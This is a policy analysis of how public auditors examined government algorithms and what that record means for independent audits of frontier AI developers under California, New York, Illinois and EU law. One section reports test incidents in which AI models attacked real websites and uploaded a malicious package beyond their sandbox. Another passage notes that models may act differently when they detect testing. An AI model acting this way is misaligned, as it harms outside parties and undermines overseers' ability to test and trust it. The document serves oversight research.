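None of the audit offices in these cases ran a full model. Lack of access is probably not the main reason, since the Dutch auditors had seen most of the models they examined. Skills and methods may be a bigger obstacle. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues report that other Dutch audit bodies were eager to start auditing algorithms but struggled because they had no methods or guidelines. Small offices can hire help, as the audit office of IJsselstein, a Dutch municipality, did when it commissioned a research firm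 to study algorithms (Vankan and de Moor, 2024). Hiring a firm gets the study done, but the office may learn less than if its own staff did the work.

These are scattered examples, and there is little systematic research on how many audit offices could read code or rebuild a model. Not every recalculation needs a specialist. An ordinary auditor could have found the swap in OXREC with a few test cases.

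### Rewarding paperwork

Auditors who mostly read documents may reward good documents. The accounting scholar Michael Power made this criticism of auditing in general in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. An audit can then reassure people while revealing little about the quality of the work.

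The Dutch audit of nine algorithms gives this some support. The Benefits Intelligence Agency passed without any figures on how often its signals were correct, while the police blamed their failure largely on missing documentation. Audited bodies also get time to prepare. The junior interior minister told parliament in a letter (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) that the audit office could not yet name the three algorithms it would examine that year, but that the organisations concerned already knew. Advance notice is normal because auditors need people to collect evidence for them, but it also gives an agency a chance to write a missing policy before the auditors ask for it.

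The audit office told the bodies that disputed its findings that its requirements came from existing laws, guidelines and security standards. This is a good answer to a complaint about arbitrary rules, but not to Power's complaint, because an agency can meet even a well-founded requirement only on paper.

A better reply is that some paperwork makes real checks possible. The evaluators' comments in Ontario and OXREC's version history were useful because they recorded what somebody had observed or changed. Power's criticism applies much more strongly to documents that only show a procedure exists, such as a policy or a vendor's declaration. Auditors could answer much of this criticism by testing whether a few of the controls they have approved on paper work.

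### What happens to the recommendations

Some audit offices publish whether bodies have carried out their recommendations, but none appears to give a separate rate for algorithms. It is easier to count what the audited bodies promised:

| Report | Recommendations | Accepted in full |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the Ontario government | 10 | 9 |
| Dutch probation service | 5 | 5 |
| Rotterdam's algorithms | 6 | 6 |
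| Chat tools in US veterans' hospitals | 3 | 2 |
| Robodebt (ombudsman) | 8 | 8 |
| New York City's hiring law | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 40 |

An acceptance rate of 89% looks impressive, but some of the promises were vague, such as Supply Ontario's on live demonstrations.

The few results available are worse. More than three years after New York's first audit of the city's AI governance, the city had not fully carried out any of the audit's three recommendations. Two of the four recommendations in the Dutch audit of 2022, on outsourcing and on IT controls, repeated ones from 2021. The second audit covered different systems, so this doesn't prove that anyone ignored the first, but the advice evidently hadn't reached everyone who needed it. Ontario's ministry acted faster on one point and says it has blocked high-risk AI websites since the audit, though the auditors have not verified this.

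Even a perfect rate of implementing recommendations could be misleading. Australia's ombudsman welcomed progress on the Robodebt recommendations only months before a court found the scheme unlawful.

### How far the findings apply

Auditors usually choose systems that they expect to have problems, as the Dutch audit office did with its nine, so the failure rates they find are a poor guide to the rate across all government AI. Suppose a government has 125 systems, of which 30 are risky. If two thirds of the risky ones and a tenth of the others would fail, the overall failure rate is about 24%, but auditing only the risky ones would give a rate of 67%. The overall rate for the Dutch government is unknown because nobody has audited a random sample of its systems.

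Three of the nine Dutch algorithms passed, and the inspectors found no coding errors in the individual sex-offence lists. Successes are less visible because an audit that finds nothing wrong attracts little attention and may not lead to a separate report.

The audits provide even less evidence about harm. Neither the OXREC inspection nor the Ontario audit examined the effects on the people concerned. Better figures exist for Michigan and Australia, where tens or hundreds of thousands of people were affected, but they come from the agency's own review, court cases and a public inquiry. A finding that a check was missing does not establish whether anyone was harmed, or how badly.

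Most of the audits also came late. Rotterdam's appeared about four years after the city started using its model, and the probation report more than seven years after OXREC's introduction. Such delays weaken the evidence more when the technology changes quickly. OXREC had hardly changed, so the findings still applied in full when the inspectors published them. AI note-taking software changes much faster. Participants at a meeting summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) pointed out that Ontario's results covered tools in use up to summer 2025, and that accuracy, security and bias can all change as vendors update their products. A vendor can cite such updates to dismiss an old finding, but the updates could also introduce new errors that the original approval would not cover.

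## What the record suggests for outside oversight of frontier AI

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. Some audited governments already used such models, for example in chat tools, but the auditors examined how officials used them, not how the developers had tested them. Oversight of the developers depends mostly on new laws, few of which require any outside checks.

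### What the law requires in December 2026

Three US states have laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and most duties fall on "large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

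| Law | Who checks | Access | Standard | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | No right for outside auditors | The developer's own safety framework | The framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | No right for outside auditors | The developer's own safety framework | The same, plus a yearly state report on incidents from 2028 |
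| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The Act and, through it, the developer's own framework | The framework, model reports, and a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| EU's AI Act and code of practice | The EU's AI Office, and outside evaluators in some cases | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | The Act, and the code for developers that signed it | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk |

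California and New York require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer's framework describes how it decides that a model is dangerous and what it does in that case. The developer must follow its framework, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not, but nobody outside the company routinely checks whether it does. The states learn about problems mainly from developers' own reports of serious incidents, which are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

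New York is building some capacity of its own. In November 2026 its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state has also launched a research centre where more than 80 researchers will test advanced AI systems and safety frameworks (Telecompaper, *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State*). The Act gives the centre no right of access to any developer's models, so it may have to rely on public versions or developers' goodwill.

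Only Illinois requires an audit. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on frameworks and model reports, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials, too, are entitled only to the redacted copy under the Act.

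The EU's rules are stricter on paper. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the voluntary code of practice promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The full safety reports go to the AI Office and not to the public.

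### How much an auditor needs to see

With "black-box" access, an auditor can send a model prompts and read the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of how the system is built. Ontario's auditors lacked even this access and worked from other people's notes on the scribes' output.

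*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need two kinds of access beyond black-box access. "White-box" access lets them examine the model's internal numbers and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about the model, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Auditors who can only send prompts to a model can miss rare failures that turn up in public use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing a dangerous answer, but if the public sends 100 million prompts a day, the model will give about 100 of them daily. Real testers don't choose prompts at random, but they still have to guess where the problem is. White-box access lets them use the model's internals to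 search for prompts that break its safeguards, or retrain it to stop refusing and see what it can do. If they also have the developer's test results, they can start from the weaknesses its staff already know about.

Black-box tests may also be a less accurate guide to how a system behaves in real use than they appear. OXREC, the Dutch reoffending tool, gives the same score whether or not it is being tested, but a language model sometimes detects that it is being tested and may behave differently. This is a good reason to want records of real use as well as tests.

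Giving auditors more access also raises the risk of theft. A stolen frontier model could be worth billions to a competitor or a hostile government, whereas a stolen copy of OXREC would be worth very little. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards that could limit this risk. Illinois lets the developer set security rules for its auditor, including bans on copying and a requirement to work on the developer's premises. Such rules are understandable, but they make the audit hard for anyone else to repeat. New York's auditors exposed the city's weak review of hiring tools by rechecking the 32 companies the city had reviewed, which they could do because the material was public.

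### Levels of assurance and the dispute over licences

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, is the most detailed proposal so far. It calls for independent experts with deep and secure access to audit the whole organisation, not just individual models. It also defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them.

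Labelling audits by level is useful because "audited" can mean very different things. The Dutch audit of nine algorithms and the inspection of OXREC were both respectable work, but only the OXREC inspection could have found a swapped formula. A label telling readers which kind of audit they were reading would have prevented some misunderstanding. The highest level would also have suited Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, where officials withheld documents from the ombudsman. Public auditors seldom plan for deliberate deception by the body they examine.

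In 2026, who should be allowed to audit frontier AI developers became a political dispute. DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that under this draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it.

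Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thinks the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company has since promised to rewrite the wording that would override some state laws. That promise does not cover the rules for evaluators.

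New York City's hiring law supports the critics to some extent. It does not require auditors to be licensed, and one auditor declared that tools had "passed" although demographic data was missing for most applicants. With registration, the government would know who the evaluators are but not whether they are competent. But a licence is of little use until someone can define a competent audit of a frontier model, and a strict early standard could exclude the few people able to do one. The government could get some of the benefit without settling that question by having its own experts redo a sample of audits each year and publish how often they disagreed with the original auditors.

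### Applying the findings to AI developers

The OXREC case is the best reason to check the running system as well as the documents, because the software was faulty for seven years while the published model was sound. The same could easily happen with a frontier model. A developer tests one version, then adds filters, hidden instructions and tools before selling it, and any of these can change what the product does. An auditor could send test prompts to the product that customers use and compare the answers with the developer's published results. The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to "materials" but does not specify whether this includes the model, so their ability to run their own tests may depend on the contract they negotiate.

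Ontario's scoring system let a bidder get zero for accuracy and still pass, which suggests setting a minimum for each safety criterion. The phrase "substantially complied" in the Illinois Act could lead to the same mistake. A developer's framework has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of the model against theft and the risks of internal use. A developer might do well on nine of them but leave its model easy to steal, and an auditor could reasonably call that substantial compliance, even though a theft could make the other nine irrelevant. Auditors would avoid this by giving a separate verdict on each subject.

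A more serious gap is that Illinois sets no minimum level of safety and lets each developer choose its own thresholds. An auditor can report that a developer has kept its promises, but the law does not require an assessment of whether those promises were good enough. The Dutch audit office faced a milder version of this problem. It found no standards written for algorithms, so it wrote its own. A private auditor hired by the developer has less authority to set standards.

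New York's employers could largely decide for themselves whether the hiring law covered them, and Dutch government bodies chose their own risk classes. The frontier laws do better, since an outsider can check revenue and computing power against accounts and chip purchases. But a developer still decides whether an updated model is "substantially modified", which determines whether it has to publish a new report, and whether a capability has crossed one of its thresholds. An auditor should look at the cases where the developer decided that a rule did not apply, since these leave the least paperwork.

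A legal right of access matters most when the auditor and the audited body are on bad terms. Australia's ombudsman had legal powers but made only informal requests, and officials deceived his office. Illinois gives the auditor a right to see materials but no power to enforce it, whereas GAO can go to court. A private auditor who is refused materials can say so in the report or resign, and the attorney general might then argue that no proper audit had taken place. Staff who come forward are another source of evidence, and could be an important one, because insiders were the first to know about several of the faults in the public cases. California and Illinois protect employees of frontier developers who report dangers. New York's law has no such provision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

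A yearly audit will often be out of date. If a developer releases a new version every two months, and an audit takes three months plus another month to publish, the developer will have released two more versions by the time the findings appear. Findings about the developer's procedures will stay relevant longer than findings about a particular model, which is one argument for Illinois's approach. Still, the Dutch probation service never had OXREC retested after adopting it, and requiring at least a partial new check after each major change would be better than relying on the calendar. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends continuous assurance that responds to changes in risk.

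Illinois requires the auditor to list any recommendations, but the developer does not have to respond to the audit, even to say which recommendations it accepts. The developer can also hire a different auditor the next year. In the public cases, the written replies were often as revealing as the findings. Supply Ontario's reply, for example, recorded its refusal to give accuracy more weight. The Illinois law could require a public reply to each recommendation and require the next auditor, even a new one, to report on what the developer did in response. This would cost little, and it is the practice of public auditors that would be easiest to copy.

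### Problems that Anthropic found in its own records

Incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, from security tests of models before release, show the problems an outside auditor would face. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, so it attacked real targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs.

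The misconfiguration was a human error, but it does not fully explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercise and never tried to hide their actions. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has since built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

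Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found that models had made use of various misconfigured test environments but had not compromised an outside system in any of these cases.

The developer found these problems itself by searching its own records. The British benefits department also found from its own statistics that its model over-flagged older claimants. Both cases are evidence for internal monitoring and against assuming that outsiders will find the most important faults. An auditor who read 10,000 of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts at random would have had about a 0.2% chance of seeing an incident, even if 100 of the transcripts had contained one. An auditor would do better to test the developer's monitoring, for example by planting a few fake incidents in the records and counting how many the system finds.

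The public knows about the attacks on real systems because Anthropic chose to disclose them. The state laws would probably not have required it, because a "critical safety incident" must generally involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. An attack on one company's website that injures nobody would not normally qualify. Auditors would want to see these smaller incidents, but a developer that expects criticism for publishing them has a reason to publish fewer. A right to see the internal incident log would make auditors less dependent on what developers choose to publish.

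The incidents also complicate the case for outside testing, because all four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. Testing a frontier model's hacking skills can hurt people, unlike recalculating a housing benefit, so auditors who run such tests need their own secure facilities or must use the developer's.

### Where the comparison with government fails

An audit office has a statutory right to see the records of public bodies, and those bodies do not choose it or pay it, so it can publish a harsh finding without losing a client. An auditor under the Illinois law depends on the developer for next year's contract, even with the ban on payment by result. If the fee is $2 million a year and a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $600,000 in expected income for the following year alone.

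Illinois and New York both already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. The states could use the same levy to pay for auditors they appoint, which would remove much of the risk of letting the audited company pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers those risks and the alternatives in an appendix.

The technical methods transfer less well than the institutional ones. The Dutch inspectors could run OXREC on every possible combination of inputs because there were only about 2.9 million. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. The inspectors also had a published formula that gave the right answer in each case, and nothing similar exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

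The public record offers almost no guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a system could help someone make a weapon. None of the public auditors ran such tests, and they had no reason to, since systems like pension calculators don't have these capabilities. For a frontier model, this may be the most important test, and a reassuring result is hard to interpret. If testers get no useful help from the model, it may lack the ability, or they may have asked in the wrong way. Better access and more time make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

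Frontier AI also needs faster audits. The Ontario audit took about 16 months from start to publication, which would be far too slow for a decision on whether to release a model. Public auditors can warn people sooner when they need to. The inspector general for US veterans' hospitals sent out a warning about chat tools about three months into the review, and the Dutch inspectors told the probation service about OXREC's errors seven months before they published. But all of these auditors were examining systems already in use, and money or a new decision could partly repair most of the harm, as when Australia refunded false debts. A catastrophe could not be repaired that way, so the audit has to come before it, when there is much less evidence to examine.

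The comparison holds best where governments are the customers. Audit offices can already examine how an agency chose a frontier model, what it uses the model for and whether anyone checks the output. They can also insist that agencies' contracts give auditors access. None of this requires a new law on frontier AI, but it would cover only a small part of what these models do.

### The case against compulsory audits

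The industry's main objection to outside audits is that nobody is ready to do them. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that CCIA, a technology trade association, argued during the passage of the Illinois bill that no credible independent audit ecosystem yet exists. The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to collect evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, not how safe a model should be.

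This is largely true today, and the New York hiring law shows the risk of requiring audits before good methods exist. But the Dutch audit office faced a similar problem in 2020 and had usable criteria within a year, despite officials' objections. The algorithms it audited were much simpler, so frontier auditors will need longer. They have until 2028, and without a fixed deadline, few firms would have much reason to hire and train people for the job.

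Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois law covers, and 0.05% of the revenue of a $10 billion company. The larger burden may be on the developer's own safety staff, who would have to spend time explaining their work to auditors instead of doing it. Scaling the depth of an audit to the risk would help. The fines are too low to be much of a deterrent. The maximum for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would save $4 million by skipping a $5 million audit the first time.

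Some critics would require only transparency for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory disclosure the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing specific tests into law, but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can check a developer against whatever it currently promises. Unchecked disclosure also has a poor record in the public-sector cases. Ontario's approved vendors all declared that they kept the necessary security documents, but several had not submitted them.

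The hardest objection to answer is that audits can give false assurance. People may take "audited" to mean "safe" when the auditor has established only that a company follows rules it wrote itself. Robodebt's defenders could point to the ombudsman's report, and a frontier developer could use a favourable audit in the same way, in its advertising or in court.

It would help if each audit report stated the level of assurance and listed in its opening paragraph what the auditor did not test. Illinois already requires the auditor to describe the method and the information reviewed, but the developer can redact the published version to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If the developer redacts the description of the tests, readers will see the verdict but can't tell how much work went into it. The simplest fix would be to bar developers from redacting that description, except for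 details that would help someone attack the model.
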